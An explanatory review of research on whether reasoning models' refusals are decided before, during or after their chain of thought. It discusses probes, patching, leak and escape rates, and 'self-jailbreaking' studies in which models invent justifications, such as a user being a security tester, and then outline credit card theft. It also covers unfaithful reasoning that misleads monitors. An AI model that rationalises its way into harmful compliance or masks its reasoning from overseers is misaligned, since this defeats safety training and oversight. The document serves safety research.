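# Can a Reasoning Model's Safe Answers Be Separated from Its Planning?

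## What would it mean for safety behaviour to be separate from planning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it writes its answer. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. The refusal appears in the answer, after the model has worked through the request and often sketched a reply. Whether the refusal depends on that working is an open question. Some mechanism might block a harmful answer at the end, whatever the chain of thought contains. Or the refusal might carry out a decision already made in the chain of thought or earlier.

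If a model's safety mechanism is separate from its planning, developers might be able to improve planning without weakening refusal, and a bad plan would not necessarily lead to a bad answer. If refusal instead arises from planning, any training that changes how a model plans may also change what it refuses.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. The software around the model places fixed markers before and after the request to separate the user's words from the model's. The model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. It first generates a chain of thought, which may identify this as a phishing email, include the possibility that the user trains bank staff, and outline a reply. A short run of fixed tokens, called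 the boundary tokens, then ends the reasoning and begins the answer stage. The answer may be a refusal, the email, or something in between, such as general advice on spotting fraud.

OpenAI documents this sequence for its open-weight gpt-oss models in a guide to their "harmony" format. In the guide's example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model opens a channel named "analysis" and notes there that this is simple arithmetic. It then uses markers to end that message and open a channel named "final", where it gives the sum. The guide warns developers not to show the analysis channel to users, because OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to the safety standards of the final answer. This shows that OpenAI trained the two stages differently, but not whether they rely on different mechanisms.

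The planning stage is everything the model generates before the answer. Its visible part is the written chain of thought, and its hidden part is the activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work which found that sentences that lay out a plan or deal with uncertainty influence the final answer more than other sentences do. The written chain may not match the hidden computation, a known failure of reasoning models that the survey calls unfaithfulness, so a harmless-looking chain is weak evidence of a harmless plan.

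In a chat model without a chain of thought, the refusal can arise at only one place in this sequence, between the prompt and the first word of the response. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that in a reasoning model it can arise at three: between the prompt and the chain of thought, anywhere along the chain, or between the chain and the answer. In the phishing case, the model might already be bound to refuse before it starts reasoning. It might come to refuse because it settled on one line of reasoning over another. Or it might plan the whole email and still refuse at the boundary tokens.

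Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. We can say a model has decided to refuse by a given point in its chain of thought if nearly all new continuations sampled from that point end in a refusal.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the transformer as a set of components that read from and write to one shared channel. For each token in the text the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

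h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the vector entering the layer and h_next is the vector leaving it. Attention brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position. The feed-forward network then transforms the information at each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, which lets researchers study what a single component contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token and samples one.

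A reasoning model uses the same layers to write its chain of thought and its answer, and attention lets it draw on the prompt and the entire chain of thought while writing the answer. The standard design does not separate a safety stage from a planning stage, so any such separation must have come from training.

In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. The residual stream and attention work the same way in both. An MoE model could therefore, in principle, use different feed-forward weights for answer tokens than for planning tokens. Whether trained models do this has to be tested. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found that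 its interventions on selected experts affected refusal but did not shift it completely, which suggests that no small fixed set of experts controls refusal.

### Which "output layer"?

When people ask whether safety sits in the "output layer", the phrase may mean any of several things. One meaning is the answer text, the part of the generation that the user sees. This is the sense that matters for the question of planning, so output-layer safety behaviour here means safe behaviour in that text.

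An engineer may instead take this to mean that safety behaviour sits in the last neural layers. Those layers run for every token, including those in the chain of thought, so they are as much a part of planning as of answering. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, took one of their main readings from the last layer at the first token of the reasoning, where planning begins. *First Token Matters* (2026) describes late layers that favour words used to open the reasoning, such as "Okay", over words that begin a refusal, even when the model goes on to refuse.

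A third use of "separate" refers to a filter outside the model. Llama Guard, for example, is a separate model fine-tuned to flag unsafe content. Such a filter is separate from planning because it is another program, so its success or failure is not evidence about the reasoning model's own refusals.

### Reading activations and changing them

The evidence on refusal comes largely from a few techniques, and they support conclusions of quite different strength.

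A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used one that estimates whether a refusal is coming:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

The vector h holds the activations at one token, w and b are numbers that the researchers fit to labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on 256 examples, and it reached over 95% accuracy on held-out examples. The probe let them track a "refusal score" from token to token through the reasoning.

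A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers using three internal units. Given 2, 3 and 4, the first unit holds 2 + 3 = 5, the second holds the full sum, 9, and the third holds 4. The output takes the second unit's value and multiplies the other two by zero. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers from the first unit without error for any input, yet overwriting the 5 with 500 would not change the network's output of 9.

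Larger models show the same gap. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary linear probes on a toy transformer and on the language model Llama-2-7B decoded their target well, but the directions they found were not useful for changing the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend precautions such as training the same probe on random labels to see how accurate it can get without a real signal. They also warn that a probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing.

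Another difficulty is that a probe may predict a refusal before the model has decided on it. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that in a deterministic model the complete input already constrains all later activations. A probe might therefore predict refusal from the prompt simply because the prompt is blatantly harmful. Probing at the end of the reasoning has a different problem. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that may abstain from acting, found that a probe predicted the coming decision no better than a text-only baseline through three quarters of the reasoning, but almost perfectly at the end, when the activations may merely reflect what the model has just written.

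To learn what a model uses, researchers have to change its internals. In an ablation, they remove a component, or the part of an activation that lies along one direction, and see how the model's behaviour changes. The best-known target is the refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one. If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", that activation carried the information about the landmark. Ablating the activation would also remove any other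 information it may hold, such as the language of the sentence.

Neither technique is foolproof. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation can be enough to restore a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose that either a model's plan or a check at the boundary tokens is enough to make it refuse the phishing request. If a researcher disables only the check, the model will still refuse, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that there was no check. Trained models do contain such backups. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, researchers disabled a component and others made up for about 70% of its effect.

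### Separate in time, in representation, in cause

Safety behaviour could be separate from planning in three senses. Refusal is separate *in time* if the model decides to refuse after it has finished planning. It is separate *in representation* if different activations carry the plan and the refusal, for instance as two different directions in the residual stream. It is separate *in cause* if we can change the plan without changing the refusal, and remove the refusal without changing the plan.

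Hypothetical models show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. One such model writes its plan for the phishing email and then, at the boundary tokens, runs a small circuit that refuses whenever the plan contains the word "password". The refusal comes after the planning, and the circuit may well keep its signal in its own direction, so refusal and planning would be separate in both time and representation. But the refusal still depends causally on the plan's wording, because the model would not have refused if the plan had said "login details" instead.

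Suppose a model marks the request for refusal while it reads the prompt. The mark passes unchanged to the answer stage, and the chain of thought plans the email without using it. Changing the plan would not affect the refusal, and erasing the mark would not affect the plan, so the two are causally separate even though the refusal came before the planning. In another model, the plan and the leaning towards refusal might occupy different directions but still influence each other at every sentence, which would make them separate only in representation.

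The "password" model also points to a problem with an independent final check. A check that ignored the plan could only judge the prompt again, so it would miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Developers therefore probably shouldn't want complete causal independence in both directions. A more sensible target is a check that reads the plan but applies the same standard whatever the plan's wording or arguments. Developers should also be able to strengthen the check without damaging the planning.

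Real models have already shown a partial separation between recognising harm and refusing, which is related to the separation between safety behaviour and planning but not the same. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models that have no planning stage. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last of the fixed tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, by asking the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", could do harm. The models tended to answer yes when their activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when pushed along the refusal direction.

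*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) finds a separation in time between signs of a safety concern and signs of refusal. Its method translates a medical model's activations into words. Signs of a safety concern appeared while the model was still reading in 11 of 14 requests that it later refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model was generating. In six other unsafe cases, the same concerns appeared but the model complied. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat early signs of concern as evidence that the model has already decided to refuse.

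### Three rival accounts

On one account, the prompt determines whether the model will refuse before reasoning starts, and the chain of thought mostly rationalises that result. Ri and colleagues found that a probe at the first reasoning token predicted the final outcome in four open-weight models, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report that they could sometimes tell whether a model would call an external tool before it had produced any reasoning tokens. If this account is right, sampling a new chain of thought for the same prompt should seldom change the outcome.

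On a second account, the model decides whether to refuse as it reasons, so the outcome depends on the path its reasoning happens to take. Yamaguchi and colleagues support this with an experiment that generated several chains for each prompt and several answers for each chain. Outcomes varied much less once they fixed the chain, as one would expect if the chain partly determines the outcome. They also caution that stable outcomes don't rule out this account, because a model may decide during its reasoning and still reach the same verdict every time.

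For safety behaviour to be separate from planning, the remaining account must be true. It holds that a check acts after the reasoning, at the boundary tokens or in the opening words of the answer, and can refuse even when the plan was to comply. Yin and colleagues found that in poorly aligned models the refusal score stayed high through the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the boundary tokens. Those models lost a refusal at that point, whereas a safety check should do the reverse. In better-aligned models the researchers saw little or no drop, and sometimes a rise. A rise could come from a late check, but it could equally come from a model about to state what it had already concluded. To establish the account, someone would have to show that a model refuses even when its plan was to comply, and that these refusals disappear when only the late mechanism is disabled.

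Different accounts may be right in different cases. The prompt may determine the response to a blatant request before any reasoning, while the response to a borderline one may depend on the reasoning. Which account is right may also vary between models with different training, even for the same request.

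## Is refusal decided before, during or after the reasoning?

The three accounts predict different things. If the prompt determines the outcome (the prompt account), researchers should be able to predict a refusal from the activations before the model writes any reasoning. If the model decides as it reasons (the reasoning account), two chains of thought for the same prompt should sometimes end differently. If a check acts at the end (the late-check account), some answers should go against the plan that precedes them. Ri and colleagues found strong support for the prompt account, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found strong support for the reasoning account. The two groups had two models in common, but their results conflict much less than they seem to.

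### What the first token reveals

Ri and colleagues studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, Olmo-3-7B-Think from the Allen Institute for AI, Phi-4-Reasoning from Microsoft and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. They needed prompts that these models would sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. The better-aligned models refuse almost everything in some standard collections of harmful requests, so the researchers chose 2,500 harder requests, most of which disguise a harmful aim. They added 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. Each model responded once to each prompt. Four classifiers then judged each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

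The probe read the last layer's activations at the first token of the reasoning. The researchers always tested it on prompts held out from its training. Its scores of 0.84 to 0.95 come from testing harmful and harmless prompts separately. A score of 0.95 means that, for a random refused prompt and a random answered prompt, the probe gives the refused one the higher probability of refusal 95% of the time. With the two pools combined, the scores rose to 0.90 to 0.97. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%.

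The researchers trained a second probe on the text of the first token alone, to test whether that word predicts if a model will comply. It could do so if, for instance, models opened with "Okay" when they will comply and with something else when they won't. The probe's pooled scores were between 0.50 and 0.60, close to guessing, so the signal lies in the activations and not in the word.

Even with that control, the probe may be detecting how blatant the request is rather than a decision, which is a problem for any early probe. Testing only on harmful requests helps a little, because the probe then can't succeed just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. But harmful requests still vary in how well they are disguised, and a model is more likely to answer the well-disguised ones.

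To find where the signal appears, the researchers also trained probes at 20 positions spread across the user's request. The signal was weak until near the end, where it rose sharply in all four models. They interpret this as the model consolidating its judgement late in the prompt. Part of the rise could also occur because a token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so activations halfway through a request cannot contain information about its second half.

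To follow the signal through the chain of thought, they measured how far apart the activations of refused and answered prompts lay at each point:

J = |m_R − m_C|² / W

Here m_R and m_C are the average activations for the refused and the answered prompts, and W is the total variation within the two groups. J started high, fell in the middle of the chain and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern, including two that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. J can fall in the middle even if the model keeps its decision. Chains about fraud and chains about chemistry differ greatly halfway through, which raises W and lowers J even if the two averages stay equally far apart. The rise at the end is also ambiguous, as late readings generally are.

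It isn't necessarily a fault if a model's refusal decision can be read early. Ri and colleagues note that some prompts are so clear that the right decision is trivial, and *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) presents a method that trains models to decide before they reason. It matters more whether reasoning can still change the outcome when it should.

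### How soon the chain fixes the answer

Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut each chain at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, their measure is

continuation variance = average over chains of 4q(1 − q)

The value for a single cut is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split four against four. If one answer differs from the other seven, it is 4 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.44. If every answer were a fair coin toss, the average would be 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

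All four models were already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the chain, and they fell further as the researchers kept more of the chain. The researchers conclude that the reasoning mostly follows the direction set by its opening and seldom corrects it.

An average of 0.2 could come from many chains that each leave a little doubt about the outcome, or from 23% of the cuts being coin tosses and the rest being certain, since 0.23 × 0.875 is about 0.2. A prompt that always leads to refusal and a prompt whose outcome depends on the first few sentences would also both score zero, because the measure only compares answers that share the same opening.

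How the model gets from the cut to the answer also matters. In a related experiment on the length of reasoning, the researchers forced the model to answer as soon as they cut the chain. If they did the same here, low variance shows that the model answers consistently after the first fifth of its reasoning, but not that the other four fifths would have left the answer unchanged.

The researchers tested this more directly by sampling 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, then comparing the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

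The reversals didn't make the models better at telling harmful from harmless requests. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped made little difference. The same trade-off appeared in most of the safety defences the researchers tested.

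These reversals count against a strict version of the prompt account, in which the chain of thought never affects the outcome, but they fit a looser version, in which the prompt usually determines the outcome and the reasoning sometimes changes it.

### When the reasoning changes sides

Chains of thought often look like deliberation. A chain may describe a request as dangerous, then suggest an innocent purpose, then return to the danger. Ri and colleagues tested whether such shifts affect the answer. They sampled four chains for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and used three other language models to label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched from one leaning to the other at least once.

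For each change, the researchers cut the chain at the last sentence with the old stance and again at the last sentence with the new one, and sampled 100 answers from each cut. They then calculated

shift = s × (q_after − q_before)

where q is again the share of refusals, and s is +1 if the new stance leans towards refusal and −1 if it leans towards compliance. If a passage raises a safety concern and the share of refusals goes from 40% to 70%, the shift is +0.3. A positive shift means that the answers moved the way the text did.

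Depending on the model, between 71% and 92% of the swings produced no statistically significant change in the answers. The main reason is that the outcome was usually already settled. In 73% to 77% of cases, at least 95% of the answers sampled before the swing agreed with each other.

A minority of changes did affect the answers, and between 87% and 98% of those moved them in the direction the text implied. These changes averaged only about 0.09 per chain in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.19 in Olmo-3-7B-Think, but they show that a safety argument in the chain can sometimes influence the answer in the way it appears to.

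The method probably misses some influence. With 100 answers on each side, a shift of ten percentage points from an even split would usually not be statistically significant. The three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences, so some of the recorded swings may not be real. More importantly, the test covers only changes of stance. A chain that leans towards refusal from its first sentence onwards adds nothing to these figures, even if that sentence decided the outcome.

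### Many chains from one prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this kind of influence by comparing different chains of thought for the same prompt. They assembled 1,946 prompts from five standard collections, mixing clearly harmful requests with borderline ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of these that they added 500 more borderline prompts for the comparison, bringing the total to 2,446. Each model wrote five chains per prompt and five answers per chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt.

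An automated judge scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful reply. The researchers measured the spread of these scores by calculating the standard deviation in two ways. They calculated it across all the answers to a prompt, and they also calculated it separately for the answers from each chain and averaged the results. If a prompt has two chains, and every answer from one scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1, the pooled spread is 0.5 and the spread within each chain is 0, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation in scores.

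The table gives the averages over all prompts.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Spread given only the prompt | Spread given the prompt and one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitating a larger Qwen3 model | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reinforcement learning, including safety training | 0.045 | 0.003 |

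Fixing the chain reduced the spread in every model, but some of that reduction comes from how the spread is calculated. Suppose the chain has no influence and one answer in 25 complies by chance. The pooled spread is about 0.20. Four of the five chains have a spread of 0 and the fifth has 0.4, so the average within chains is 0.08, less than half the pooled spread. The averages for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

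The results for individual prompts are much harder to dismiss. GPT-OSS-20B wrote five reasoning chains for one borderline question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. Every answer from two of the chains was a full reply, and every answer from the other three was a refusal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers to a request about identity theft also split completely by chain. Such splits would almost never occur by chance. The prompt was identical each time and the outcome followed the reasoning, so the prompt account is wrong for prompts like these.

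The last column of the table is relevant to the late-check account. In GPT-OSS-20B, almost none of the spread remained once the chain was complete, while in the other three models at least half did. Some of the remaining spread may only reflect answers that complied in more or less detail, but the rest means that the same finished chain could lead to either a refusal or a harmful reply. A late check could explain this, but the random choice of the answer's opening words would have the same effect.

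### Where along the chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentences that decide the outcome. They gave the model the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first sentence of a chain of reasoning, then with the first two, and so on. At each step, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten separate times. Because the model could keep reasoning instead of having to answer immediately, later sentences could reverse the effect of earlier ones. The researchers tested two models on 32 prompts each, choosing prompts whose outcomes varied widely between chains but hardly at all within a single chain.

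As defined earlier, an outcome is decided once nearly all new continuations end the same way. On these prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached that point early, often after a single sentence. GPT-OSS-20B reached it more gradually, as the spread of outcomes narrowed over the whole chain of reasoning.

The researchers also gave the distilled model different opening sentences for the same request and sampled 15 completions from each. Two openings that restated the request in nearly the same words had average scores of 0.98 and 0.00, meaning that one almost always led to a full harmful reply and the other always led to refusal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher, scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two sentences. Some other openings gave averages near the middle. The researchers suggest that both models may have inherited a link between certain openings and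 certain outcomes from DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

This supports the reasoning account but offers little reassurance. The outcome depends on the chain of thought, but a trivial difference in phrasing can decide it, so the model isn't weighing the request in any useful sense. Yamaguchi and colleagues think distillation may be responsible, because a student model learns to imitate how deliberation looks without learning its purpose. They also caution that the two models differ in size. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model and had explicit safety training, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

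### How both findings can be true

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how a first-token probe can predict refusal well even when the model's reasoning affects whether it refuses.

Suppose we have 100 prompts. The model always refuses 40 of them and always answers another 40. For the remaining 20, it is equally likely to refuse or answer, depending entirely on which chain of thought it samples. We sample one response per prompt and train a probe on the first token of the reasoning.

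Suppose the probe classifies all 80 settled prompts correctly. On the other 20 it does no better than chance, because nothing at the first token determines the outcome, so it gets about 10 right. Its accuracy is then 90%, and its ranking score is about 0.98, because the only pairs it cannot order are those in which both prompts are unsettled. The chain of thought decides the outcome for all 20 unsettled prompts, but a researcher who saw only these figures might conclude that the model decides before it reasons.

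If a probe made no mistakes on settled prompts and guessed on the rest, the published balanced accuracies of 88% and 76% would mean that the outcome depends on the reasoning for about 24% and 47% of prompts, respectively. These accuracies are therefore compatible with a large role for the reasoning. The percentages aren't estimates for the models that Ri and colleagues tested, since a real probe also makes mistakes on settled prompts.

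The low continuation variance fits the example too. If the first sentence settles each of the 20 uncertain prompts, as it often did in the distilled model, the variance after a fifth of the chain is zero. If all 20 are still completely undecided at that point and the model finishes its reasoning, the average variance is 0.2 × 0.875, or 0.175, which is still below the 0.2 that Ri and colleagues report as their upper limit.

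Yamaguchi and colleagues measured a spread in the same range. In the invented model, the spread would be 0.10 given only the prompt and 0 given the chain. They measured 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B, which would result if about 9 prompts in 100 were equally likely to go either way, and 0.212 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which corresponds to about 42 in 100. The share of open cases therefore seems to vary widely between models. It also depends on which prompts the researchers choose, and the two groups chose differently.

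So the prompt may decide refusal for most prompts, while the reasoning decides it for contested ones. The contested prompts matter more for safety because they include the disguised or ambiguous requests that a model is most likely to get wrong.

### Does the prediction improve during the reasoning?

If some outcomes are undecided when the reasoning starts, a probe should predict them better as it sees more of the chain. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this on models that learned to reason from worked examples and had no further safety training. The models included two DeepSeek-R1 distillations and three sizes of s1.1, which was trained on only 1,000 science and mathematics problems. The researchers cut each chain off after every sentence, generated a new answer from each cut, and trained a probe to predict from the activations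 whether the answer would be safe.

They scored the probe by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the probe finds most of the safe answers and seldom mislabels an unsafe one. On one collection of harmful requests, a probe given full chains of thought from the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model scored 69. Guessing in proportion to the share of safe answers scored 27, and the best method that used only the text scored 52. Seven graduate students, working on a smaller sample, also did worse than the probe. For the two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, the probe beat the text classifiers on F1 but not on a second measure.

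The probe performed better as the reasoning progressed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose nearly linearly from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The result was the same whether the model had 500 or 4,000 tokens to think with. The researchers judged that a monitor would need about half of the reasoning to be reliable.

Neither the prompt nor the reasoning alone explains these scores. A score of 50 before any reasoning suggests that the prompt already carries a good deal of information about the outcome, and the rise from there suggests that more is settled during the reasoning. Probes trained only on finished reasoning chains also predicted the outcome from unfinished ones, and did so better than probes trained for that purpose. This suggests that the stance a model holds partway through its reasoning usually lasts to the end.

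The F1 scores are not comparable with the 0.84 to 0.95 reported by Ri and colleagues, because the measures, models and prompts all differ. Chan and colleagues also warn that their finding is a correlation and that the causal mechanism remains unclear.

### Tests that change the start

Interventions give stronger evidence than probes about whether the start of the reasoning matters. *First Token Matters* compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. As the models processed a harmful prompt, the refusal signal in the distilled models partly tracked the signal in the chat models. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the distilled models but stayed strong in the chat models.

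The researchers then forced the distilled models to begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word. On one set of harmful requests, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 49% to 20% in the Qwen-based 7B model and from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based 8B model. Strengthening the refusal direction at that one position had a similar effect. They also trained an artificial token to make each model safer, which cut the two rates to 5% and 2% when placed at the start of the reasoning. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt raised the rates to 65% and 42%.

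Since the prompt stayed the same and the outcome changed, reading the prompt had not finally settled the outcome. But it was decided very early, which agrees with the finding that one opening sentence can settle a distilled model's answer. In the Llama-based model, opening with a full safety phrase also raised the score on an over-refusal test from 5% to 22%. The safer opening made the model more inclined to refuse in general, so the gains did not show that it was judging requests better.

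The evidence outside refusal is also mixed. Esakkiraja and colleagues could sometimes predict a tool call before any reasoning. When they pushed the activations along the direction associated with that decision, the model's choice flipped in between 7% and 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new choice instead of resisting it, much as we would expect from the prompt account. In *Why2Speak*, by contrast, the decision whether to act or abstain usually formed in the second half of the reasoning. When a reasoning model decides may depend more on the type of decision and the model's training than on any general rule.

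Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one distilled model depends jointly on the written chain of thought and the activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues' ablations also suggest that refusal has no cleanly separate mechanism, because removing a refusal direction damaged the models' general abilities too.

### A late check that usually agrees

None of these results rules out a check after the reasoning. Suppose the invented model has a check at the boundary tokens that either keeps the finished plan or replaces it with a refusal. It keeps the plan on 97 of the 100 prompts and replaces it on the other three, and it always makes the same decision for the same plan.

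The first-token probe would lose at most about three percentage points of accuracy, too little to notice. The spread among answers sampled from the same finished chain would stay at zero, because the check treats identical plans identically. The near-zero spread for GPT-OSS-20B therefore shows that the finished chain almost completely determines the answer, but not whether the answer carries out the chain's conclusion or a further mechanism reads the chain and makes a separate decision.

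There is some evidence that the outcome can still change this late. Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score of some poorly aligned models dropped at the boundary tokens, so a measurement halfway through the reasoning would have predicted refusals that never came. In the medical model studied in *What the model knows but does not say*, signs of explicit refusal clustered at the opening words of the answer. If a late change can remove a refusal, it could also add one, but neither study shows that a check does so.

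To detect such a check, researchers have to look at the cases where it would conflict with the plan. The invented model has three such cases. In each, the chain of thought ends with a plan to comply, but the answer is a refusal.

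## How often do the reasoning and the answer disagree about safety?

Researchers can look for such cases in real models by judging the reasoning and the answer separately and counting how often the two judgments differ. Each can be safe or unsafe, so there are four possible combinations.

| Reasoning | Answer | What it might suggest about a late check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Nothing, because there was nothing to stop |
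| Unsafe | Unsafe | There was no check, or it let the answer through |
| Unsafe | Safe | A check may have stopped a bad plan |
| Safe | Unsafe | Harm entered at the answer stage and no check caught it |

Only a safe answer after unsafe reasoning could show that something checks the model's plans, and the number of such answers is meaningful only relative to how often the reasoning was unsafe. If a model gives ten of them in 20 cases of unsafe reasoning, something stopped half of the bad plans, but ten in 1,000 cases is only 1%, which could easily be chance.

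### Fifteen models, two scores each

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted these combinations for 15 reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, several sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 with two of its distilled versions, and commercial models from Anthropic and Google. Each model responded to about 41,000 prompts from seven public collections, which mix plain harmful requests, real user queries and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

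Two other language models scored the reasoning and the answer separately, from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk), on 20 principles such as physical harm, privacy and child safety. The researchers averaged the two models' scores for each principle and counted the reasoning or the answer as unsafe if any of its 20 averages was at least 4. For physical harm, a 4 means step-by-step instructions for hurting someone, while a detailed description without instructions gets a 3.

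They call unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer a *leak*, because the harmful text still reaches anyone who can read the chain of thought. Safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer is an *escape*. The table gives the rates for nine of the 15 models, as a share of all prompts.

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
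| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Both kinds of disagreement are rare. GPT-OSS-20B's leak rate amounts to about eight prompts in 41,000.

The weaker models produced harm in both stages much more often, judging by another 2,000 prompts that the researchers held out from the same collections. On these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced unsafe reasoning 354 times and unsafe answers 360 times. If it leaked at the rate in the table, about 17 of the 354 unsafe chains led to a safe answer, or one in 20. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, another open-weight model, produced 237 unsafe chains and 212 unsafe answers, so at least 25 of its unsafe chains, about one in ten, were leaks. These rough estimates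 suggest that when these models' reasoning contained serious harm, their answers usually did too, so any late check they have stops very little.

The better-aligned models are harder to read. Their reasoning seldom reaches the threshold, so there are few bad plans for a check to stop.

If the check works, leaks should also be more common than escapes, but escapes were more common in six of the 15 models. In the two distilled DeepSeek models, the rates are nearly equal, as scoring noise would produce. If a chain and its answer are about equally harmful and both are close to the threshold, small differences in scoring will push one over the threshold and not the other, about equally often in each direction.

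Noise of that kind can't explain why DeepMath-Zero-7B leaked nearly five times as often as it escaped, or why reasoning was more severe than answers on average in all 15 models, although the largest gap was only 0.028 points on the five-point scale. A check could produce this pattern, but so could the length of the reasoning, because a long, exploratory text has more chances to contain one harmful passage and the score depends on the worst-scoring principle.

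### Models that talk themselves into complying

Two studies looked at how models come to give harmful answers despite recognising the harm. Both call this self-jailbreaking but define it differently.

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine models trained to reason, mostly on harmless material such as mathematics and code. The chat models from which these were built gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 clearly harmful requests. After reasoning training, the rate was between 60% and 95%. When a user asked for a strategy for stealing credit card details from a shop's customers, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Nothing in the request suggested this, but the model then outlined the theft.

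Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain with at least one excuse of this kind. In more than 85% of those cases, the chain had also identified the request as harmful. When the researchers asked some of the models whether each request was safe, those models were right 95% to 99% of the time. So the models could still recognize harmful requests, as a late check would require, but this didn't stop them from giving harmful answers.

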